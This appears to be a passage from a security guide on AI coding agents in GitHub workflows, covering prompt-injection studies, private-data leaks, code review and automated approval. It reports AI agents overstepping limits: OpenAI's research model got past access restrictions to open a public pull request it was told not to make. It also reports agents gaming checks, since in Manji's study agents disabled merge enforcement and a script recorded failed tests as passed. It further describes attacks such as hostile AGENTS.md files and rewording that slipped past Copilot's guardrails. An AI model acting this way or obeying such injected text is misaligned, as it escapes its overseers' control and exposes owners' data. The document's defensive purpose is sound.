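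### GitInject's tests in real pipelines

Some workflows run an AI agent, which might review each pull request or repair failing tests. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection in these workflows. Such an agent runs inside the workflow, whereas a cloud coding agent pushes a branch that triggers it. The study is still relevant here because it shows what unmerged files can do on a workflow's machine, and a repository may well use both kinds of agent.

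For each test, the researchers' software created a temporary GitHub repository and installed a real workflow in it. The software then submitted a pull request or issue containing hostile instructions, checked the outcome and deleted the repository. The study covered eleven attack scenarios and five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. The researchers ran each scenario five times. When an attack aimed to mislead a code reviewer, a language model judged whether it had succeeded and the researchers checked each reported verdict.

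At least one serious attack succeeded against agents from each of the four providers. The most effective attacks used instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md within the pull request. The workflow copied the file with the rest of the proposed code onto its machine, and the agent treated it as guidance from the repository's owner, so an outsider didn't need to get the file merged first. Seven of the nine models compared followed instructions in such a file, though six of the nine refused every direct instruction of this kind in a pull request's description or an issue. Some attacks exposed the workflow's token or another key, and others led the agent to overlook a security flaw in the code it was reviewing.

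Ordinary barriers stopped some simpler attempts. For example, the sandbox had removed the token from the settings that the agent's commands could read, and network rules blocked data from reaching an outside server. But the checkout step had saved a copy of the token to disk, where a different attack found it. Turning off that copy, which takes one setting, reduced the number of successful pull-request attacks from nine to six, and all five legitimate review tasks still succeeded. When the researchers also restricted the agent's tools and removed Markdown files, the text format used for AGENTS.md, two attacks still worked and one legitimate task failed.

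These details explain why the researchers tested real pipelines. They compared the results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task with the predictions of three simulated benchmarks. Fourteen of the attacks worked on GitHub. The best benchmark, AgentDojo, identified only four of them, and the other two identified none, because the simulations left out details such as the saved token.

One attack that the researchers excluded from their results is especially relevant to cloud agents. It put instructions in the output of a failing test. A second agent read that output to repair the failure, then marked unreviewed code as an official release. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the repair workflow never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork. A cloud agent's branch is in the repository itself, so that restriction wouldn't apply. If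 a tampered library made one of the shop's tests fail with a hostile error message, a repair agent in the workflow might read and obey it.

The results don't give a reliable success rate. An attack that failed in all five runs could still work up to 43% of the time, and the providers may have changed their products since the researchers reported the flaws. The study also leaves out workflows that need a person's approval. That requirement would have stopped every attack unless someone approved the workflow, so the protection from Copilot's approval button depends on how carefully the person checks before clicking it.

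### Keeping secrets away from unreviewed branches

A test workflow is safest with a read-only token, made-up data and no valuable keys. A team can make read-only access the repository's default, but a workflow file can override that, so an agent that can edit the file may be able to restore write access on its own branch.

Production secrets need a limit that the agent can't change in a commit. GitHub lets administrators create environments, which are named groups of secrets with conditions for their use. The shop could put its deployment password in a production environment, allow only the main branch to use that environment and require a person to approve each deployment. If the agent then removed the main-only line from the deployment workflow, the job might start, but GitHub would withhold the password. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* recommends treating any workflow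 that uses production secrets as a critical risk and restricting it in this way. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes a tightening of the branch condition. For pull requests, GitHub now checks the reference on which the workflow runs, not the name of the proposed branch.

A required review by the team named in CODEOWNERS controls what reaches main, but an edited workflow can run from the agent's branch before the merge. A ruleset that blocks pushes containing changes to workflow files prevents this. GitHub also blocks an app from pushing such changes unless it has a separate permission for editing workflow files. An agent that upgrades libraries rarely needs this permission, so the owner should withhold it where the provider allows.

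Agents often have good reason to edit the test script, so the shop can't lock it without making the agent much less useful. Instead, the shop has to assume that the script may contain anything and keep secrets out of the job that runs it.

GitHub advises companies that run workflows on their own machines to isolate those machines from internal resources and not to reuse them between runs, so that a program left behind by one job can't interfere with the next.

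## Information that leaves through pull requests and comments

A firewall can stop the agent's machine from contacting an unknown server, but the agent still has to report its work to the code host, where other people can read it. An injected instruction can cause the agent to leak data in that report. When GitHub described the design of Agentic Workflows in March 2026, it warned that secrets could leak through issues, pull requests and comments.

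### Who can read a pull request

Everyone who can see a repository can read its pull requests, including the descriptions, comments, commit messages and branch names. That usually means colleagues, contractors and connected apps if the repository is private, and anyone at all if it is public. Marking a pull request as a draft prevents a merge but doesn't hide it, so strangers may read Copilot's commits in a public repository before the reviewer does.

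Suppose the shop's invoice code is public. While fixing the date, the agent copies a useful example from an error log into the pull request's description, along with a customer's name and address. The reviewer notices and closes the pull request, which keeps the code out of main but leaves the description on the page. Deleting the branch doesn't remove the description either. Someone can edit it, but GitHub may already have emailed the original text to people who follow the repository.

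In a public repository, the warning that Copilot adds after its firewall blocks a request could itself reveal the name of an internal server.

Automatic checks catch some leaks. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its MCP server, which lets agents use GitHub's functions, would block a call to a public repository if it detected an exposed secret. The user can normally override the block. Such a check suits passwords and keys, many of which have a recognisable format, but not a customer's address or a paragraph of a business plan, which look like any other text.

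Images are even harder to check. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, including images of customers' billing records. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of a change. The agents worked in a terminal, and GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach images to a pull request, so they put the images in new public repositories and linked to them from the private pull requests.

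No attacker was involved, and the agents were trying to make their work easier to review. In 93% of cases the images were under an employee's personal username, where a company that checks only its own repositories wouldn't find them. The agents evidently had credentials to create a public repository. Copilot cloud agent couldn't have used its own, narrower credentials to publish images this way.

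### GitLost

On July 6, 2026, Noma Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, disclosed that an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows had leaked information through an ordinary comment. These agents are read-only by default and pass their proposed comments to a separate job for posting. Levi describes the workflow that Noma tested in *GitLost*. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It then read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

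Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It also asked for the contents of a file in a private repository. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted it in a public comment. An outsider could have done the same without a password or access to the private repository.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the researchers used their own repositories, so no other organisation lost data. Copilot's guardrails had blocked the hidden request when it stood alone, but a small change in wording got it through. The guardrails were a weak barrier because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

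The agent's read-only access didn't prevent the leak, because posting a comment was part of its job. GitHub cleans an agent's output before posting it, and as of September 2026 the steps it lists include removing secrets, restricting links and limiting length. But the file in Noma's test was a README, the introductory page of a project, and nothing in its format would mark it as confidential.

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights puts more of the blame on a workflow with excessive permissions. Both descriptions are fair, because the customer chose to give the agent wide access, but GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this use of it.

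GitHub knew about the disclosure in advance, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Noma had proposed a documentation note warning customers about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that, as of July 8, GitHub hadn't added the note or answered questions from the technology site The Register.

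Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation but had not published a security advisory or added the flaw to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, Noma considers the underlying design flaw unfixed.

GitHub's software for Agentic Workflows does have protections aimed at this kind of leak. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on July 12, lets customers opt out of default limits on moving data from private repositories to public places. One limit restricts the agent to public repositories, and another depends on who can see the place where the agent is about to write. Customers can lift both limits at once or exempt particular tools from the second, though the software's strict mode rejects the general opt-out. The change doesn't mention GitLost, so it isn't clear whether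 GitHub added the limits in response. The limits are a better defence than the model's refusal because they don't depend on how an attacker words the request.

*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that no real attack using GitLost had been confirmed by September 7, 2026. That is only mildly reassuring, because the owner could delete the public comment left by a successful attack and tell nobody. Attackers are trying the general method. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had seen prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors.

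The combination of permissions behind GitLost had also been seen before. In May 2025, Willison described an attack in which a user asked Anthropic's Claude to look at a repository's issues, and Claude opened a pull request that exposed the names of the user's private repositories. Willison pointed out that GitHub's MCP server combined access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send data out.

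### How much the agent can read

An agent can disclose only what it has access to, so its comments reveal nothing new if everyone who can read them can already read everything the agent can. GitLost depended on the agent having access to private repositories but writing its answer in a public one, where people without that access could read it.

GitHub limits Copilot cloud agent to the repository where it is working. Agentic Workflows have wider access by default, according to GitHub's documentation, but still can't read other private repositories. To let the agent read those, a customer has to supply another credential, such as a personal access token.

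| Agent | As of | Repositories it can read | Private code from elsewhere that a public comment could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | July 2026 | The one it is working in | None |
| Agentic Workflows, default | May 2026 | Its own and all public ones | None |
| Agentic Workflows with an added token | May 2026 | All that the token covers, unless the customer sets a limit | Anything in those private repositories |

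Suppose the shop keeps its payment system in a private repository, separate from the public invoice code. A hostile issue about invoices could lead Copilot to write a foolish comment, but Copilot couldn't quote the payment code. If the shop instead used an agentic workflow with a token for all its repositories, the same issue could expose the payment code, the staff handbook and plans for a new product, with no extra effort from the attacker.

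A customer can narrow the workflow's access by limiting the token to selected repositories or by using the allowed-repos setting to confine the agent to the current one. By default, the agent can read everything the token covers. Since June 2026, customers no longer need a personal token just to run an agentic workflow (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). They still need an added credential to read other private repositories, so a team that finds such a credential in a workflow should ask whether the task requires it.

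Copilot's limit covers repositories but not every other source of information. The cloud agent can also receive material from Microsoft 365, Slack and the work-tracking program Jira. If the shop connected its internal Slack to an agent working on the public invoice code, a private remark could end up in a pull request description. The passwords in the Agents store are another exception, because people who can read the repository normally can't see them.

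Agentic Workflows also has a filter for public repositories that hides text written by anyone except owners, members and collaborators. A workflow that sorts bug reports from the public has to turn this filter off to read them. It can do its job with access to a single repository.

A company that can't narrow the agent's access can require approval before anything is posted. In Agentic Workflows, the job that posts the comment can wait until a named reviewer has read it. A reviewer could have stopped the comment in Noma's test, but waiting for approval removes much of the benefit of an automatic reply.

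### The pull request that OpenAI's model opened

Opening a pull request can itself be unauthorised, whatever the quality of the code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes such a case. OpenAI was testing an internal research model, built to work alone for long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The research model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model being trained.

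OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. It got past restrictions that should have blocked outside access and opened a pull request in the contest's public repository.

The contest's instructions were correct for ordinary participants and hadn't been planted as a trap, but they conflicted with what OpenAI had told the model. A coding agent can face the same conflict whenever it reads a library's contributor guide. If the shop's agent found a bug in version 3 of the date library, it might well see an invitation in the guide to submit a fix, along with an example that triggers the bug. The shop may not want to publish an example drawn from its invoices.

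OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record-setting entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, read the pull request and then produced one of those entries during a test by another company.

The result became public as soon as the page appeared, whether or not the contest's organisers merged anything. Branch protection on their repository would only have kept the model's code out of the main branch. An agent with Copilot's restricted credentials couldn't use them to open a pull request in another project, but one with a developer's personal token might be able to.

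OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and other incidents. It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop the work and alert the user. The monitor covers the whole session because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to retain them. When it replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

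### Unwanted pull requests

The contest's participants could use what OpenAI's model sent them, but a pull request can be a nuisance to the people who receive it, even when its sender fully approved it. An agent can prepare a change in minutes, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to work out what it does and whether the project needs it. If twenty users of the date library each ask an agent to fix the same bug, the library's maintainers may get twenty different fixes and have to spend time rejecting nineteen of them.

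Only people with write access can start Copilot, so a stranger cannot use the project's own agent in this way. The stranger can still run another agent on a fork and submit the result.

GitHub's own tools create some of this work. Dependabot, which updates libraries automatically, opens pull requests to update a component of Agentic Workflows that another program is supposed to manage. GitHub tells customers not to merge these pull requests and explains how to make Dependabot ignore the component. One setting solves the problem because Dependabot follows fixed rules, but no such setting would cover twenty strangers' agents.

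Automated comments give reviewers more to read. On July 12, 2026, the GitHub pull request about private data received more than a dozen automated messages while Copilot and a human colleague worked on it. An early one noted that the draft had no code yet. Later ones reported test results, listed the programs on an agent's machine and included two short poems about the tests. This was an extreme case, because GitHub uses that project to test its agents and the project's developers had chosen to run them, but a reviewer still had to find the useful comments among the rest. One message warned that a security check had failed to produce a result. The check was set only to warn, so the agent's output, another pull request, still went ahead.

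GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, recommends a workflow called Repo Assist as the starting point for any public repository. Repo Assist reads each new issue or pull request and sorts it with labels or comments, and agents that change code wait for its decision. This saves maintainers some of the sorting, but an error could cause them to overlook a good contribution from a newcomer.

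GitHub's *Reopening Copilot Business and Enterprise signups* mentions that owners of repositories under personal accounts can also block a user directly from a comment on an issue or pull request. Blocking stops a persistent sender, but it doesn't prevent the first unwanted pull request or single pull requests from many different people.

Other settings restrict a project's own agents. An organisation can block its workflows from opening pull requests, although an agent may still be able to post its proposed code in an issue or comment. Agentic Workflows can also stop references to other issues from becoming links. Without that setting, an agent that mentions another project's issue can add an entry to that issue's page, where that project's maintainers will see it.

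## Review and approval before merging

Someone still has to decide whether to merge an agent's work. The disposable machine, network rules, credential limits and branch rule restrict what the agent can do while it works, but they don't test whether its code is correct. For example, they wouldn't stop an upgrade that puts the wrong date on invoices, because that error doesn't involve a blocked website or a stolen key. Pull-request review is often the last chance to catch such an error before it reaches customers.

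### What the reviewer has to judge

The pull request page shows the agent's description of its work, the diff, the test results and any comments. A reviewer can usually tell from these whether the agent completed the task described in the issue. Unrequested changes, such as a deleted folder in a long list of files, are harder to spot, and it is harder still to notice that something is missing.

The shop's reviewer asked about the shipping labels only because they already knew that the labels print dates. The diff didn't mention the labels. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) asked two engineers at a London start-up about their reviews of agents' work. Both said that review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff.

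Reviewers also need to check the description, because the agent wrote it and may have repeated its own misunderstanding. If the agent changed the invoice test to expect March 4, it might accurately report that it had updated the test for version 3, and a reviewer who read only that sentence would find nothing wrong.

When a pull request upgrades a library, the diff shows the new version number and a checksum (a short code that identifies the exact package), but not the library's own code, which can be thousands of lines long. The reviewer therefore relies on the library's maintainers for most of the code they are approving.

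### Why the requester's approval doesn't count

GitHub normally prevents the author of a pull request from approving it, so that at least two people see each change. When Copilot is the author, GitHub also doesn't count the approval of the developer who requested the work, because otherwise the code could reach main with only one person involved. If one of the shop's developers assigns the upgrade to Copilot, another has to approve it, though the first can still read the code, comment on it and ask for changes.

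The rule matters only where branch protection requires an approval. In a repository without that requirement, the requester can mark Copilot's draft as ready and merge it without anyone else's approval.

If a developer works alone and their repository requires an approval, they can't merge Copilot's pull request until they find an outside reviewer, exempt themselves from the rule or remove the rule. Most will probably remove it, which makes their own reading the only human review. They can still require the tests to pass before merging.

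Developers may still be able to approve pull requests they asked an agent to write if the agent opens them through its own app, because GitHub's ordinary rule bars only the account that opened a pull request from approving it. Self-review is common in any case. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

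This developer didn't write the code, so they may notice problems its author would miss. But they wrote the request and are likely to share any mistake in it. If the issue mentions only invoices, the person who wrote it may never think of labels. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work appears to get more or less independent review than people's work, depending on whether this person is counted as a reviewer or an author.

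### How people have reviewed agents' work

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by five coding agents: Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public research dataset, and were made in 2,807 popular public GitHub repositories between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The researchers searched titles and descriptions for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and confirmed 1,293 as security-related, or 3.85% of all the pull requests. For comparison, they also examined pull requests written by people in some of the same repositories.

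| Closed pull requests | Share merged | Median time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security-related | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 0.11 hours |
| People, security-related | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

Maintainers took longer over agents' security changes and discussed them more, with an average of 2.5 comments against 1.0 for other changes. Much of the difference in merge rates comes from the size of the pull requests rather than extra caution. When the researchers sorted pull requests by description length, a rough measure of size, maintainers merged short and medium security changes about as often as other changes. They merged security changes less often only among the longest pull requests, at 53.4% against 60.2% for the rest.

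The closing times are a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. The median for agents' other changes is less than seven minutes, and for Codex it is just over one minute, which is too short to review unfamiliar code. Codex users can read the diff before opening a pull request, so many had probably already decided to merge by then. Codex supplied almost two-thirds of the sample, which pulls the overall median down.

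Several later studies reuse AIDev, so they don't independently confirm one another. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of the agents' pull requests. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 16% had some visible human involvement. These figures include unmerged pull requests, and some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

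The low figure also depends on which repositories use agents heavily. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in about 30% of the pull requests from each group. However, about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on people's pull requests. A comment such as "fix the failing test" counts as review activity even if its author hasn't read the code.

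More recently, Agarwal and colleagues used a different dataset and found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the level for people's pull requests.

Reviewers may have become less thorough as they reviewed more pull requests from agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall.

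Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, meaning that people check less after repeated good experiences. But they did not measure the code's quality, and agents improved during 2025, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but not the predicted decline in the language of reviewers' comments. Habituation is therefore plausible but unproven. It is also compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' findings, because more pull requests can get a human review while each reviewer approves more readily.

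Teams that use coding agents may save time on writing code but spend some of it on extra review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### A merged change isn't necessarily a safe one

A merge rate records what maintainers decided. It can be high because the code is good, the tasks are easy, or reviewers barely look at the changes. It also depends on who has permission to merge.

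*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in five repositories, where almost all the agents' work came from Devin. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's. Someone other than the author had approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's, but once approved, they were merged at almost the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people. Much of the remaining gap came from people merging their own work. Of the pull requests that nobody else had approved, 61% of the people's were merged, usually by their author, compared with 12% of the agents'. In one project, a deletion submitted under a person's name was merged, but the same deletion stalled without approval when it came from a bot account.

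In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a program that finds common faults, on code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems made the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. They concluded that a successful merge doesn't reliably indicate good code.

Another approach is to count how often developers later undo a change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked agents' merged pull requests for 90 days and compared them with human work from repositories that also used agents.

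| Author | Share reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into a program, and found them in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. On these measures, agents' code was no worse overall than people's.

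Neither measure shows that the code was safe. A pattern search can't confirm that an attacker could exploit what it finds, and it misses faults that depend on the rest of the program. A revert happens only if someone notices the problem, so code with an undiscovered flaw counts as a success. Developers also choose different agents for different tasks and may have given Codex easier ones. The data end in July 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the much stronger agents available now.

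### The flaw in Snowflake's workflow

On June 18, 2026, the data company Snowflake merged a pull request that changed workflows in one of its public repositories. One workflow sent the title of each newly opened issue to Jira. The old version treated the title only as data, but the new one inserted it into a command, so anyone with a GitHub account could write a title that made the workflow's machine run commands of their choice. That machine held a token for Snowflake's internal Jira.

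The security company Wiz (2026) found the flaw on June 23 with Red Agent, an autonomous AI tool. Red Agent exploited it to obtain the token, which could read Snowflake's engineering, compliance and bug bounty projects. Wiz reported the flaw that day. Snowflake repaired the workflow within hours by restoring the old method, and replaced the token on June 24. According to both companies, nobody else had used the flaw.

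Wiz at first blamed AI for writing it, because the merged commit listed Copilot Autofix as a co-author. Autofix suggests repairs for problems that GitHub's code scanner finds. It is a different product from Copilot cloud agent, and there is no sign that the cloud agent took part.

*GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (The Next Web, 2026) traces the unsafe lines to a commit of August 25, 2025, which GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer. Autofix had changed a different file. When Snowflake merged the pull request, it squashed the commits into one, and the combined commit listed Autofix as a co-author. Wiz corrected its account the same evening, adding that it was unclear whether the engineer had used AI. Its technology chief, Ami Luttwak, told ITPro that looking at a pull request's co-authors "is not enough" (*Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over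 Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*).

The unsafe lines had existed for almost ten months, but outsiders could exploit them only after they were merged from a separate branch. The checks before the merge failed to stop them.

According to Wiz, GitHub Advanced Security, which includes GitHub's code scanner, analysed the final version of the workflow file but didn't flag the flaw. Wiz also says in its corrected post that Copilot checked the change and cleared it. GitHub denies this and says Autofix neither reviewed nor contributed to the faulty lines. The two companies are competitors of a kind, since Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub. The logs that could settle the dispute aren't public.

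Whether a human reviewed the change is even less certain. Unblocked's *The Snowflake Copilot Autofix Incident* (2026) states that a human reviewer approved it but cites no evidence. It explains the approval by saying that reviewers lacked context. Unblocked sells software that provides such context, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation is plausible. The diff replaced one way of handling the title with another that could look like a simplification, and nothing in it explained why the old method was there. The workflow also contained a condition that seemed to limit who could trigger it but allowed everyone to do so.

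GitHub had publicly warned about this kind of flaw in July 2025, a month before the engineer's commit. Unblocked points out that specialised checkers for workflow files look for this pattern. Running one on every pull request would have been more dependable than relying on a reviewer to remember the warning.

### Missed flaws at 40 and 200 changes a week

Even a careful team misses some flaws, and agents can greatly increase the number of changes it has to review. A simple formula gives the expected result:

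missed flaws = number of changes × share with a flaw × share of those flaws that reviewers miss

As a hypothetical example, suppose the shop receives 40 proposed changes a week, 2% of them contain a serious flaw, and reviewers miss 20% of the flawed ones. The shop would receive about 42 flawed changes a year and merge about 8 of them. If agents raised the total to 200 proposed changes a week and both rates stayed the same, it would receive 208 flawed changes a year and merge about 42.

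The last condition is unlikely to hold. If each review takes half an hour, 40 changes a week take 20 hours and 200 take 100 hours, the full working time of two and a half people. Reviewers who don't get that time will probably read less carefully. If they missed 30% of flaws instead of 20%, the shop would merge about 62 flaws a year. Manji cites Anthropic's report that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing those at half an hour each would occupy almost 1,900 people for eight hours a day.

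To merge 200 changes a week without missing more flaws than before, the shop would have to cut either the share of changes that are flawed or the share of flaws missed to a fifth of its earlier level, or combine smaller cuts in both. It could also limit the damage from each flaw, for example by releasing changes to a few customers first.

### What automated checks can detect

Automated checks are the easiest way to lower those shares. Copilot cloud agent runs CodeQL, secret scanning and dependency analysis on its own code before handing it over. Copilot code review, a separate product, comments on the finished pull request.

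| Check | What it looks for | What it could miss in the shop's upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Known patterns of insecure code, such as text from a web form reaching a database command | An invoice with the wrong date |
| Secret scanning | Text in the format of a known kind of password, key or token | A customer's address in a test file |
| Dependency analysis | Library versions with publicly known vulnerabilities | A version that an attacker tampered with that morning |
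| Copilot code review | Problems that a language model notices in the diff and related material | Shipping labels that the material doesn't mention |

The first three compare code with known problems. They are good at finding a familiar mistake in a large change, where a tired reviewer might overlook it, but they can't check whether the software does what the shop wants. Code that dates an invoice March 4 can be secure even if the shop wanted a different date. A clean result means only that the scanner found no known problem, as in Snowflake's case.

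Copilot code review can take the purpose of a change into account because it reads the title, the description and any instructions the team has written. If those instructions stated that the shop dates everything in New York time, Copilot might flag the rewritten test. But GitHub warns that it can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and can report problems that don't exist. Its suggested fixes may also be insecure, so GitHub tells customers to supplement Copilot's reviews with careful human review.

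According to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, which reproduces GitHub's announcements, Copilot code review found 61.3% of the critical bugs in a benchmark called ReviewBench. Combining two models raised this to 66.2%, at a cost of $3 per pull request, but still missed about a third of the critical bugs. The system merges duplicate findings and, in one version, counts how many reviewers reported each problem.

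Teams can set this review to start automatically. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. An organisation first has to allow reviews for members without a Copilot licence, because no licensed person is attached to a bot's pull request. From July 20, turning on GitHub's Code Quality product also automatically set Copilot to review every pull request into the default branch, but GitHub (2026) reversed this in August after customers objected.

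### Copilot's approval and automatic merging

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 1, 2026) announced a public preview in which Copilot's approval can count toward the number of approvals a repository requires. Before then, Copilot's reviews were only advisory. The feature is off by default. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone doesn't count toward the requirement.

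Enterprise administrators can keep Copilot's approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation. Organisation administrators can turn them on or off for all repositories, turn them on for particular ones, or let each repository's administrators decide. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain files. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's, so an agent can't use the approval of a harmless version to cover later changes.

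GitHub's separate auto-merge feature merges a pull request as soon as it meets all the repository's requirements. Someone has to turn it on for each pull request, but can do so before the code has been tested and approved. If Copilot supplies the only required approval, nobody has to look at the finished code before it reaches main.

One attraction of automatic review is speed. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones, perhaps because work was piling up. An automatic reviewer doesn't have that kind of backlog or lose concentration after forty pull requests. It can also apply the same checklist to every change, leaving people more time for the few changes that could do serious damage.

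The main objection is that the author and the reviewer may miss the same mistakes. A model that wrote the wrong date because it lacked the shop's time zone won't catch the mistake as a reviewer if it still lacks that information. Using a model from another company may help, but not if it lacks the same information. The author and reviewer can also read the same hostile text. The GitInject tests included attacks that made an AI reviewer overlook a security flaw, and if the reviewer's approval counted toward merging, such an attack could help the flaw reach main.

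Shared blind spots can greatly reduce the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose the shop handles 200 changes a week and Copilot misses 38.7% of flaws, as in GitHub's single-model benchmark. The comparison is only illustrative, because the benchmark's bugs may be easier or harder to find than the shop's. If Copilot replaced the human reviewers, the shop would merge about 80 flawed changes a year instead of 42. If Copilot reviewed the code as well and its misses were unrelated to theirs, the number would fall to about 16. But if Copilot missed every flaw the people missed, the number would stay at 42.

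Copilot's approval also weakens the requirement that a second person approve the work. A developer could ask the cloud agent for a change, let Copilot code review approve it and then merge it alone. GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for the cloud agent's own pull requests. For someone who works alone, Copilot's approval would technically satisfy a required-approval rule without an independent human decision. A larger team can keep an independent human reviewer by requiring two approvals, since Copilot can supply only one.

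Some teams were already letting agents approve and merge code. Manji, the technical lead of the start-up Bashi AI, studied 786 pull requests that the company merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. The company was preparing for a security audit and required approval from someone other than the author. It ran many Claude Code sessions through Manji's GitHub account. Unlike Copilot cloud agent, these sessions could approve and merge pull requests.

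From October 3 on, all 263 merges into main that didn't come from a dependency bot had a valid approval and a passing test. But 71 of them, or 27%, depended entirely on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. The agent was sometimes passing on Manji's decision and sometimes making the decision itself, as Manji had allowed. Manji kept no record of which approvals the agent had decided, and GitHub recorded them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

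Manji also checked whether each merge had an approval and a successful test on the exact version merged. Every merge met this rule where branch protection was active. Outside those cases, Manji found agents turning off enforcement for individual merges, a script that recorded failed tests as passed, and an agent that merged a chain of pull requests through unprotected branches in under a minute. These findings show that a recorded approval may not mean that a person read the code. They come from one small company and were reported by the person who ran the process, so they don't show how common the practice is.

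Copilot's own approvals appear under Copilot's name, so it is at least easier to see that an agent gave them. For agents that use people's accounts, Manji recommends recording who made each decision separately from which account submitted it, and giving the agents' credentials no access to the settings that control the agents. A team that wants automatic approval can start with files where a mistake would do little harm. The shop might let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but require a person to approve changes to the invoice code, database migrations and workflow files.
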